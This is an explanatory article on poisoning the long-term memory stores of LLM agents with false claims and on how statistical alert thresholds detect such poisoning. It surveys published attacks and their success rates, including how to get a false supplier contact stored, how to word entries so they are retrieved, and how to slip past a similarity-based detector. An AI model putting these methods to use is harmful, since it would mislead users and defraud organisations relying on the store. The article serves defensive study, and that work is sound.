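# Poisoning a learned knowledge store with false claims: how alert thresholds work and how far they can detect coordinated attacks

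## What is a learned knowledge store, and what does it mean to poison one?

A learned knowledge store is a persistent collection of entries that a software system writes from its own interactions and consults in later tasks. An entry may hold a claim about the world, a user's preference, a passage from a document or a record of how an earlier task went. Such stores have become common in systems built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, because an LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once and keeps nothing between sessions on its own. With a store, an assistant can use something a user mentioned in March to answer a question in October. Poisoning a store means getting false or harmful entries into it so that they influence later answers or actions.

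### Kinds of store

The most familiar kind of learned knowledge store is the long-term memory of an agent, an LLM system that can use tools to send email or edit files, for example. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides this memory by content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes, and procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows. A false entry in procedural memory can do the most harm because it directs the agent's actions instead of only informing them.

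A retrieval corpus is a body of documents, such as a company wiki or a set of manuals, that a system searches for passages before the model answers. People usually write the documents and the system only indexes them, but this division is less clear when an agent files its own notes in the same wiki. Several agents or users can also share one memory, so an entry from one person's session can affect the answer another person gets. Much of the measured evidence comes from single-user memories (Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their study), so applying its figures to shared stores requires some caution.

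The following sections use the same example, in which a manufacturing company gives its 200 staff one assistant with a shared store of 10,000 entries. The assistant takes in what staff tell it, reads their documents and incoming email, and answers questions such as whom to write to about an invoice. One entry correctly lists the accounts contact at the company's bearings supplier. An attacker wants to plant a false contact so that staff who ask will send payment correspondence to an address the attacker controls.

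### One claim from writing to use

The false contact must be written to the store, retrieved and used before it does any damage. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) expresses these three stages in two formulas. If M is the store before a session and U is the input in that session, the store afterwards is M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), where W is whatever writes new entries. In a later session with input U′, the answer is y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)), where R retrieves entries and G is the model that generates the answer. In this setup the attacker influences only U, so the attack can affect y, perhaps weeks later, only through M′.

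Commonly, either the model that talks with the user writes to the store by calling a memory tool, or a separate program, a memory manager, goes through the exchange afterwards and extracts statements worth keeping. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but no documents, so a false claim in a document could reach the store only if the assistant first repeated it. The stored text may also differ from the source. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of poisoning in five memory systems, sorts the poisoned content found after an attack into exact copies, transformed versions that keep the meaning, and fragments that keep part of it.

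Retrieval selects a few entries from thousands, usually by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more, that a separate model computes from a piece of text in such a way that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in a space of many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

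Here q is the embedding of the query and e is the embedding of an entry. Their dot product, q · e, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖e‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, in two dimensions, suppose a question about the bearing supplier's invoices has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the entry with the supplier's contact has (0.8, 0.6), and an entry about the canteen menu has (0.96, −0.28). All three vectors have length 1, so the contact entry scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the menu entry scores 0.576 − 0.224 ≈ 0.35. Top-k retrieval sorts all entries by this score and passes the k highest to the model.

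The calculation does not measure whether an entry is true. A false contact for the bearing supplier covers the same subject as the correct one in similar words, so it tends to score about as high. An attacker who can guess the likely questions can word the false entry to score higher, as Pulipaka and colleagues do in one step of their attack.

The poison fraction is the share of all entries in the store that the attacker supplied. With top-k retrieval, it can differ greatly from the retrieved share, which is the attacker's share of the entries retrieved for one query. Suppose the company's assistant retrieves five entries for a question, and four of them are false contacts for the bearing supplier. If these are the attacker's only entries, the poison fraction is 4 in 10,000, or 0.04%, while the retrieved share for that question is 80%.

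Some systems supplement top-k similarity with keyword search or follow links between entries. Others let a second model choose the relevant entries or place the whole memory in front of the model each time. Dash and colleagues compared HERMES, an agent that loads a snapshot of its memory at the start of every session, with OpenClaw, which consults its memory only when it calls a search tool. Retrieval is therefore hardly an obstacle for a false entry in HERMES.

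In the use stage, the retrieved text and the user's question are both in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. The model may repeat the false contact, compare it with the correct one or ignore it. If it has tools, it may also act, for example by sending the invoice itself.

### What separates store poisoning from related attacks

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Its effect typically ends with the session. In the post *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the software-security foundation OWASP describes the new problem as an agent carrying untrusted input forward as well as processing it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preference about where to forward invoices. An agent without memory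 might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the supposed preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has gone from its context.

An attacker who poisons training data changes the model itself. The inserted examples affect numerical weights across the model, so nobody can trace the effect to a particular sentence. Poisoning a store leaves the weights unchanged. In most stores, the false entry remains a piece of text that an operator can read, trace and delete, provided the system keeps the entry's provenance, which is the record of where it came from, who caused the system to write it and when. Deleting the entry may not be enough, because summaries and indexes derived from it can survive, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*.

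An attacker can poison a store with instructions or with false claims. An instruction tells the system to do something and often has recognisable wording, whereas a false claim, such as a wrong contact, has the same form as any other fact. Dash and colleagues similarly distinguish payloads with detectable linguistic markers from those without, and all four prompt-injection detectors they tested caught fewer of the payloads without markers. One attack can involve both an instruction and a false claim. In Pulipaka and colleagues' design, the document contains an instruction to store something, but the resulting entry may read as a plain preference or fact. When it does, a filter that looks for instructions could find one in the incoming document but not in the store.

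Coordinated poisoning uses several entries, accounts or sources to support one target claim or action. A single false contact competes with the correct one, but four can push the correct entry out of the top five, and the model may treat them as independent confirmation. Repetition can also help when an agent writes to memory. Dash and colleagues describe attacks that repeat a claim across sources, word for word or in paraphrase, because an agent that condenses its history into memory tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance.

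A cluster of agreeing false entries does not prove that several sources were at work, however. An agent that acts on a poisoned entry may write its own record of having done so. In one memory system that Yang and colleagues tested, A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions in which poison surfaced involved entries written or rewritten after the original attack. The attacker had inserted text once. (The poison fraction, as defined above, leaves such copies out.)

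### The attacker's access and knowledge

An attacker with direct write access is in the strongest position because they can place entries in the store at will. In the company, that might be an employee who can edit a wiki that the assistant searches. An attacker limited to ordinary queries talks to the assistant as any user would and has to get the system to write the false entry itself. *InjecMEM* (2026) assumes a single interaction of this kind, with no ability to read or edit the store. An attacker may also never talk to the assistant and control only content that the system will read, such as an email or a web page. Dash and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues both study this case and assume that the attacker cannot see what the store contains.

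An attacker's position also limits how well they can coordinate. Someone with write access chooses the wording, number and timing of the entries. An outsider who emails the company depends on which emails the assistant processes, when it processes them and how it paraphrases them.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the alarm. The usual levels of knowledge come from work on image classifiers, including *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which tested ten methods for detecting manipulated images. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, which include the threshold if the store has an alarm. An adaptive attacker is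 one who knows the detector, and possibly its threshold, and shapes the attack accordingly.

The levels are ordered, which saves work in testing. If an attacker who is unaware of the detector already gets past it, nothing remains to be learnt from the harder cases, and if an attacker with perfect knowledge fails, Carlini and Wagner reason, one with less knowledge will fail too. (The second inference holds only if the perfect-knowledge attack was a good one.)

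### When an attack counts as successful

The attack success rate is the share of targeted queries on which the system gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. It is the product of the success rates at each stage. Suppose the company's assistant stores the false contact in 90% of attempts. Once stored, the entry is retrieved for 50% of the questions about the supplier, and when the model has it in context, the assistant passes on the false address 60% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27%, less than half the 60% measured at the last stage alone. The rates can be multiplied only because each later one is measured on just the cases that passed the stage before.

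Measured rates multiply in the same way. For A-MEM, Yang and colleagues found poisoned content among the retrieved entries in 89.84% of later sessions, and the agent carried out the attacker's objective in 23.39% of those. The product is 21%, which matches the rate they report over all later sessions. The calculation needs no separate factor for storage because the 89.84% is a share of all later sessions, including those in runs where the system had stored nothing.

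Published figures with the same name often measure different stages of an attack. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the writing stage alone. Yang and colleagues use it for the session in which the poisoned text first appears, before memory plays any part. *InjecMEM* reports retrieval success of up to 35.4% and attack success of up to 76.6%. Lin and colleagues, summarising the same attack, give 76.6% as the success rate conditional on retrieval and 35.6% as the joint rate of retrieval and attack success. A joint rate cannot exceed the retrieval rate in the same experiment, so these figures presumably come from different configurations or versions, and they should not be multiplied together.

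The choice of queries matters just as much. Pulipaka and colleagues found that poisoned entries about a user's preferences and beliefs had retrieval rates of 90–95% on related questions and 3–8% on unrelated ones. An average over both would depend mostly on the proportion of related questions in the test.

A success rate per query also understates the effect of persistence. In the company example, the false address is stored once, but staff ask about the supplier repeatedly. If ten questions each had an independent 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) of producing the false address, the chance of at least one success would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 87%. Real questions resemble one another, so their outcomes are correlated and the true figure would be lower. The gap still appears in Yang and colleagues' A-MEM results, where the attack succeeded on 21% of later tasks but at least once in 46% of runs.

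### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A statistical alarm begins with an anomaly score, a number meant to be higher under attack than in normal operation. For the company's store it might measure how far a new entry departs from what existing entries state about the same supplier. The alert threshold is the score above which the system raises an alarm, blocks the entry or quarantines it. The detection rate is the share of attack cases that exceed the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that exceed it. Suppose that over some weeks the assistant writes 1,000 benign entries and 10 poisoned ones:

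| | Score above threshold: alarm | Score not above threshold: no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 poisoned entries | 8 detected | 2 missed |
| 1,000 benign entries | 20 false alarms | 980 passed |

The detection rate is 8 in 10, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Of the 28 alarms to investigate, 20 concern harmless entries. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but could miss more of the attack.

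A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, and vice versa. Among the detectors that Dash and colleagues tested on incoming text, PromptArmor caught 67.67% of memory-poisoning attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. DataFilter caught 23% and raised alarms on 53.33% of benign inputs, so an alarm from it was, if anything, evidence that the text was harmless. Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors for manipulated photographs needed a false alarm rate of 40% to detect 70% of them, which they considered a failure in itself.

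A case in such a table can also be a group of entries or a period of time, with one score for the whole. This can change whether an attack looks unusual. Four new entries with the same false contact might each score as ordinary, but four new entries about one supplier's contact details in a single week would be unusual for this company.

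## How do false claims get written into a store through ordinary use?

An alarm has nothing to score until something prompts the company's assistant to write the false supplier contact. An outsider cannot directly order this write and must rely on whatever makes the assistant store things in normal operation. Dash and colleagues sort these occasions into four write channels. Each channel has a trigger, the event that starts a write, and an authority, which determines what the entry contains.

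### Four write channels and nine weaknesses

An explicit write happens when the agent's input contains a request to remember something and the agent stores what the request specifies. Users rely on this channel, but an email or a web page can contain the same kind of request. A policy-driven write happens without a request, when the model judges that a new item fits the developer's standing instructions to keep useful information. An email stating that the bearings supplier has a new accounts contact would easily qualify.

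In a compaction write, the agent condenses what has happened into notes when a conversation outgrows the model's context or a session ends. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. If one step of an invoice-processing task came from a malicious document, the assistant can end up repeating that step for every later invoice. The incoming text dictates the entry only in an explicit write. In the other channels, the model decides what to keep, so the attacker has to supply something that looks worth keeping.

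Dash and colleagues attribute the success of attacks through these channels to nine weaknesses, including two in the model and two in the prompts that govern memory. The model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text and can mistake data for instructions. It also cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from when several share its context. The prompts use vague criteria for what to store, such as "relevant" and "important", and those for condensing a conversation do not separate trusted from untrusted sources.

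The other five are part of the architecture. Nothing checks an entry between the decision to write it and its storage, and all sources share one context. An outsider can influence when compaction happens by supplying a long document that fills the context sooner. Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it. An agent that refines its procedures through use counts each error-free run as confirmation, so later revisions build on a planted step.

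Only three of these weaknesses are needed for a plain false claim to enter the store: the model's poor grasp of sources, the vague criteria and the lack of a check before storage.

### Agents that write and read eagerly

Dash and colleagues measured the consequences with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases in which an agent encounters poisoned material during an ordinary task. A second model then inspects the agent's memory, and a later session tests whether the agent acts on the entry. HERMES and OpenClaw, the two agents tested, stored the attacker's content in an average of 50.46% of cases, and an average of 41.05% of the stored entries influenced the later session.

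The rates behind that average differ widely between HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES stored the content in 66.67% of cases and acted on 64.70% of what it had stored, while OpenClaw stored it in 34.25% of cases and acted on 17.40% of that. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an end-to-end rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. The gap is wider for plain false facts. HERMES stored 64.50% of them and OpenClaw 8.33%, which works out to roughly 27% and 0.5% end to end.

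HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to keep, condenses its history after only 2,200 characters and loads its memory into every session. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to write and read memory more freely are easier to poison. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two agents that run the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and differ in several respects at once. Nobody varied how freely a single agent writes and reads memory while holding the rest fixed. The benchmark also delivered some material, such as emails and web pages, as a labelled block of text, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it with a tool.

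### From write access to ordinary documents

Early experiments assumed an attacker who could do much more than supply a document. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) let the attacker place records in the store, examine the embedding model, and get a chosen trigger phrase into the user's request. They attacked agents for driving, question answering and health records. Requests containing the phrase tended to retrieve the poisoned records, while the agents handled other requests as before.

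They report a retrieval rate of 82% and an end-to-end success rate of 63% with a poison fraction below 0.1%. Their abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which is hard to reconcile with the 63%. The attack works by moving requests that contain the trigger into a region of the embedding space away from ordinary entries. In principle, an outlier score could detect that isolation.

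*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no direct write access to the store, only a user account on a system whose users share one memory. The attacker's queries lead the agent to produce reasoning that substitutes one record for another, such as using patient B's data to answer a question about patient A. The agent stores each query with its reasoning, and the attacker repeats the process until the stored queries look like ordinary ones. When another user later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these stored queries and their reasoning as examples to follow.

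The attack was tested on a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, it got its records stored in 98.2% of attempts and produced the malicious reasoning in 76.8%. The setup made it easier to get records stored, because these agents use feedback from the user to decide whether to keep a record, and during the attack that user is the attacker.

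Pulipaka and colleagues tested attacks by an outsider who controls only a document, has no account and gives no feedback. They used 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal, with documents from 15 kinds of source such as news articles, legal filings and code. For each way of writing memory, they reused one attack text instead of tailoring it to every document. They measured storage, retrieval and use separately, because a model that rarely stores the false memory would otherwise leave too few cases for studying the later two stages. The table gives their results for 200 goals that require the agent to act, such as changing how it handles files. The last two columns come from a smaller set of later sessions on related tasks.

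| Model | Stored, when the model writes memory itself | Stored, when a separate manager writes it | Retrieved on related tasks | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

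The models differ most in the writing stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few of these memories and often refused explicitly, yet it acted on 60% of those it later found in its context. Resistance to a malicious document evidently does not extend to the same claim once it is in memory. Part of the difference in the writing stage comes from the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. When all the stages were run together and a separate model chose the memories, the success rate on related tasks ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% for these goals. For goals that concern only what the assistant says, such as a false preference, it ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%. On unrelated tasks it never exceeded 5%.

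### False claims inside records of success

A stored record of a past task carries an implied recommendation when the system kept it on the grounds that the task went well.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) imitated such records in an attack on the GPT-4o-based data-analysis agent of MetaGPT, a framework for software-engineering agents. The agent read a file that looked like project documentation and ran code contained in it, which built a store of 110 records. Of these, 100 described sound practice, and 10 described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as if they were proven methods. For 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the store. The agent combined the top three results of a keyword search with the top three of an embedding search, so a poisoned record had to reach the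 top three in only one of them.

The measurements cover only retrieval, not how often the agent would have copied the shortcuts. Srivastava and He also describe their setting as close to one in which the attacker knows the system's internals. If an agent runs code from any document it reads, that behavior is a more serious vulnerability than its memory.

In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026), the stored records are genuine discussions. Three agents discuss a multiple-choice question in two rounds, and the system saves the discussion if the team's answer is correct. On a later question, all three agents see up to three of the most similar records. One of the agents is malicious. It helps the team get an earlier question right, but adds a false statement that bears only on a later one. Because the team's answer is correct, the system saves the false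 statement with the rest of the discussion.

Ahn and Chang ran this on 100 target questions from each of three tests, MMLU-Pro (reasoning), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). The next table shows how often gpt-5.4-nano agents switched from the correct answer to the attacker's. G-Memory is an existing system that organises past discussions into a hierarchy and returns one full record with some general insights.

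| Memory and attack | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic memory: false claim made only in the current discussion | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Basic memory: poisoned record, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Basic memory: poisoned record, attacker present | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory: false claim made only in the current discussion | 2.5% | 25.3% | 10.5% |
| G-Memory: poisoned record, attacker absent | 9.9% | 13.9% | 18.4% |
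| G-Memory: poisoned record, attacker present | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |

With the basic memory, a false claim did far more damage as a stored record than when another agent stated it directly, even after the attacker had left. Ahn and Chang attribute this to the credibility of past team success. In some cases the honest agents recognised the evidence for the correct answer and still followed the record. The pattern was less consistent under G-Memory. On TruthfulQA, a poisoned record alone was less effective than the direct claim (13.9% against 25.3%), partly because the system retrieved the record for only about half of the target questions.

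The attacker in this study had several advantages. It knew the target question and the order of tasks in advance, and it could plant its claim in up to three of the ten tasks before it, in a store that began empty. The system also judged success against an answer key, which a deployed assistant lacks. Still, the manufacturing company's assistant would have the same basic flaw. Suppose an employee mentions the false accounts contact while helping the assistant trace a late delivery, and they find the delivery. A rule that keeps successful conversations would keep this one, although finding the delivery did nothing to confirm the contact.

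Ahn and Chang also had another model audit the discussions afterwards, and counted an attack as successful only if the auditor flagged none of them. With the basic memory, this cut the success rate from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA. A false step in reasoning is visible in the transcript, but a reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell a false medical fact from a true one, and a false supplier address is closer to the medical case.

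### What rewriting removes and what it keeps

In the experiments on past tasks, the memories mostly returned their records as stored. Many other systems use a model to extract facts, merge notes or write summaries, which changes what an attacker can rely on. Yang and colleagues compared five systems by adding one poisoned passage to the end of a single tool result, then having the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, do a series of further tasks.

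Four of the systems kept some version of the poison in about 98% of runs or more. Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, kept it in 61%, presumably because the extracted facts were sometimes too general to include it. Graphiti kept it in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only 33% of later sessions. It stores whole episodes, but its search returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored episode contained the poison word for word, but the facts returned for the query omitted it.

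Rewriting therefore most disrupts attacks that depend on form. An instruction with conditions attached, or a passage that needs its exact wording, may reach the store as a fragment that no longer works. A simple claim survives much better because a summary is meant to preserve meaning. Any competent paraphrase will keep "The supplier's accounts contact is now this address", but it may drop the fact that the information came from an unsolicited email, the one detail that would have helped a reader to doubt it.

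Summarising can help the attacker. In Dash and colleagues' tests on HERMES, the attack that repeated a claim so that the summary would include it had the highest storage rate, at 85.17%.

An attacker who can run trials beforehand can also adapt to the rewriting. Yang and colleagues refined the poisoned passage for each memory system using feedback from trial runs in a separate environment. In Mem0, the storage rate rose from 61% to 77%, and the share of later tasks on which the agent carried out the attacker's objective rose from 8% to 21%. In Letta, a system with a core memory that stays in context, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of cases in which the agent acted on the retrieved poison rose from 24% to 64%. The agent also retrieved the original entry together with later copies more often, which may have made the claim look established.

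### Competition from legitimate entries

Most of these experiments started with an empty or small store. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested MINJA on a store that already held legitimate records. Their health-record agent retrieved the three stored queries most similar to the new one, measuring similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other.

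With an empty store, the attack made the agent use the wrong patient's data in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the store held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question, these rates fell to about 6% and 0%. Increasing the number of poisoned queries from two to four made no significant difference. Retrieving more records raised the rates to 20% and 13% with five records, and to 38% and 27% with ten.

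In the last condition, the store held six legitimate and four poisoned records, so an agent that retrieved ten records could retrieve the whole store. For GPT-4o-mini, the malicious content then reached the context in every trial, but the success rate was 38%, compared with 62% for the empty store, where the content had also always reached the context. Legitimate records apparently keep poisoned ones out of the context when the agent retrieves only a few records, and give the model a correct example to copy when both are in context.

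These results all come from one pair of patients and one question, in up to 50 variants of the attack. Some conditions may have had fewer usable trials, since percentages such as 6.67% and 26.67% would fit 1 and 4 successes out of 15. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to become very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records, but they did not test this.

The size of a store is also a poor guide to how well it resists false claims. Two of their six records concerned the patient under attack, and these probably provided much of the protection. In the manufacturing company's store, only one of the 10,000 entries gives the correct contact for the bearings supplier, and the other 9,999 are unlikely to be retrieved for a question about that supplier's invoices. An attacker would do best to target subjects on which the store holds little, such as a company's less important suppliers.

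Yang and colleagues ran a larger test, filling each memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, averaging some 500 messages, before exposing the agent to the poison. The agent then carried out the attacker's objective on 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM, 2.6% with Mem0, 1.5% with Graphiti and none with Letta. The harmless conversation barely changed how often the poison was stored. It weakened the attack mostly at retrieval, where the poison competed with more entries. The attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs with Memora and 31% with A-MEM.

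Sunil and colleagues also tried adding the missing check before storage. A guard model and several rules gave each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1, and the system stored only entries with a high score. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the check rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of the 82 were attacks. Every accepted entry, poisoned or harmless, scored 1.0, and every rejected one scored 0.4 or less, so moving the threshold between those values would not have changed which entries were stored.

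### Use outside the laboratory

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on public chat products. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. They picked these cases from attacks that had already worked in their experiments, which is why Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 24 times here but so rarely in the table above. The trial confirms that the attacks work on deployed products, but it can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

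It is harder to establish whether actual attackers use the technique. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, an article for the technology site ITPro, O'Flaherty (2026) describes it as one that researchers and security companies are warning about. Dash and colleagues mention real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but they give no figures. Security researchers who report such an incident may also have staged it to show that the attack is possible.

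The best sign that people are using this kind of poisoning in practice comes from commerce. Yang et al. and Pulipaka et al. both cite a February 2026 post by Microsoft's Defender security researchers, "Manipulating AI memory for profit", on what Microsoft calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Pulipaka et al. treat it as evidence that planting lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory is practical in realistic settings.

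Their results suggest why this use might come first. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to get stored, while data theft goals were harder. A stored preference for one brand also looks harmless to a filter and to the user, and it earns the seller a little each time the assistant recommends something. The evidence for fraud like the invoice example, and especially for coordinated sets of false entries, is still mostly experimental.

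## How is an alert threshold set, and what does it promise?

The manufacturing company has thousands of ordinary entries in its store, but probably no confirmed example of a false supplier contact. Most operators are in the same position, so they set the alert threshold from benign data alone. They gather a calibration set of entries they believe are benign, compute each entry's anomaly score, and place the threshold near the top of those scores.

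### Placing the threshold

The simplest rule uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ (the spread around the mean) of the calibration scores. The system raises an alarm when a score exceeds μ + κσ, where the operator chooses κ, often 2 or 3. If benign scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), κ = 2 gives a false alarm rate of about 2.3%. For other distributions, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most 1/(1 + κ²), which is 20% at κ = 2. Both figures assume that the operator knows μ and σ exactly instead of estimating them from a sample.

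*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) applies a version of this rule to repairing the memory of poisoned agents. Suspicious records get low scores in this method, so it flags records that score more than a chosen number of standard deviations below the mean. At each iteration, it recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the records it is inspecting, including the poisoned ones.

A quantile rule makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For a target false alarm rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold so that only 1% of the calibration scores lie above it. This works if future benign entries come from the same distribution as the calibration entries. That condition can fail without an attack. If the company starts a new product line, for example, honest entries about unfamiliar suppliers may exceed a threshold that last month's entries rarely reached. The threshold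 is also imprecise when the sample is small. With 50 calibration entries, a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate depends almost entirely on the highest score.

The conformal p-value corrects for the size of the sample. For a new entry with score s and n calibration scores, it is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

and the system raises an alarm when p is no greater than the target rate α. Suppose the company has 999 calibration scores, four of which are at least as high as the new entry's. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and an alarm with a 1% target goes off. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, state the guarantee: for a benign entry, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. If the new entry and the calibration entries are independent draws from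 one distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in their joint ranking. It therefore lands in the top 1% no more than 1% of the time.

With n calibration entries, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 50 entries this is about 2%, so an alarm with a 1% target can never go off. When Bashari and colleagues calibrated on clean sets of at most 50 items with that target, they detected nothing.

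The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, but the company has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the false alarm rate varies between sets. If scores have no ties, the rate for a given set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 scores and a 1% target, the actual rate is between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. The paper also derives adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these are larger, so fewer outliers trigger an alert. With 1,000 calibration scores, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

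A defender against coordinated poisoning might want to pool weak evidence from many entries. But the p-values all depend on one another because they share a calibration set, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new entry looks a little suspicious. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect on Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test. With three times as many new entries as calibration entries, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% became 20.5%. They also give a correction for this dependence.

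None of these rules limits the number of missed attacks, because the calibration set contains no information about attacks. Random scores would satisfy the conformal guarantee, but at a 1% target they would flag 1% of honest entries and 1% of poisoned ones. The detection rate depends on the scores of the attacker's entries, which the attacker can partly control.

### A score based on recent questions

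*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) presents a detector that checks each candidate entry before storage. It assumes that the system will retrieve a false entry only if the entry resembles the questions it targets. The detector keeps a rolling history of recent queries and compares the candidate's embedding with each of them. The basic score is the highest cosine similarity. The deployed version averages this with the mean similarity over the whole history, so that it also reacts to entries that target many questions. The detector rejects an entry if its score exceeds μ + κσ, usually with κ = 2, where μ and σ come from a benign reference set.

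Suppose the history holds two queries, one about the bearings supplier's invoices with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and one about the canteen with (0.96, −0.28). The false contact has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its similarities to the queries are 0.96 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.78, so its combined score is (0.96 + 0.78)/2 = 0.87. If benign entries have a mean score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the threshold is 0.79, so MEMSAD rejects the entry.

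It would also reject a true update if the supplier had changed its contact, because the update's wording, and so its embedding, would be similar to the false claim's. The score measures how relevant an entry is to what people ask, and the most relevant entries are often the most useful.

Gowda's main theorem concerns an attacker who tries to lower the alarm score. For the basic score, the detector and the retriever both use similarity to the closest query, so any small, continuous change to the embedding that lowers one lowers the other. The same holds for any alarm score that always rises with similarity. If a score does not always rise with similarity, the attacker can follow some continuous path to an embedding with higher similarity and a lower alarm score. Gowda concludes that an attacker cannot reduce the risk of detection without losing retrieval rank.

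Lowering a false entry's similarity to avoid the alarm does not necessarily lower its rank. If the threshold on the basic score were 0.80 and the fifth-best competing entry had a similarity of 0.60, a false entry at 0.70 would not trigger the alarm and would still reach the top five.

The link is also looser for the combined score. In the two-query example, moving the false contact's embedding from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) raises its similarity to the invoice question from 0.96 to 1, but lowers its combined score from 0.87 to 0.84 because it moves away from the canteen question. Gowda excludes such cases by assuming that raising the highest similarity never lowers the mean too much, and reports that this held for six embedding models. But the proof shows only that the directions in which the two scores rise fastest form an acute angle, so in a space with hundreds of dimensions, some changes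 could still lower one score and raise the other.

### An error that calibration cannot remove

Suppose benign and poisoned entries both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, and poisoned entries score higher by ρσ on average. If the two kinds are equally common, the best threshold lies midway between the two means. The error rate there is

Φ(−ρ/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is about 16% at ρ = 2 and 31% at ρ = 1. A larger calibration set places the threshold more accurately, but the two distributions overlap just as much as before.

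Gowda derives that the number of calibration entries needed grows in proportion to 1/ρ². The average of N scores has a sampling error of about σ/√N, and the threshold is useful only if this error is small compared with the gap ρσ. A gap half as large therefore requires four times as many entries.

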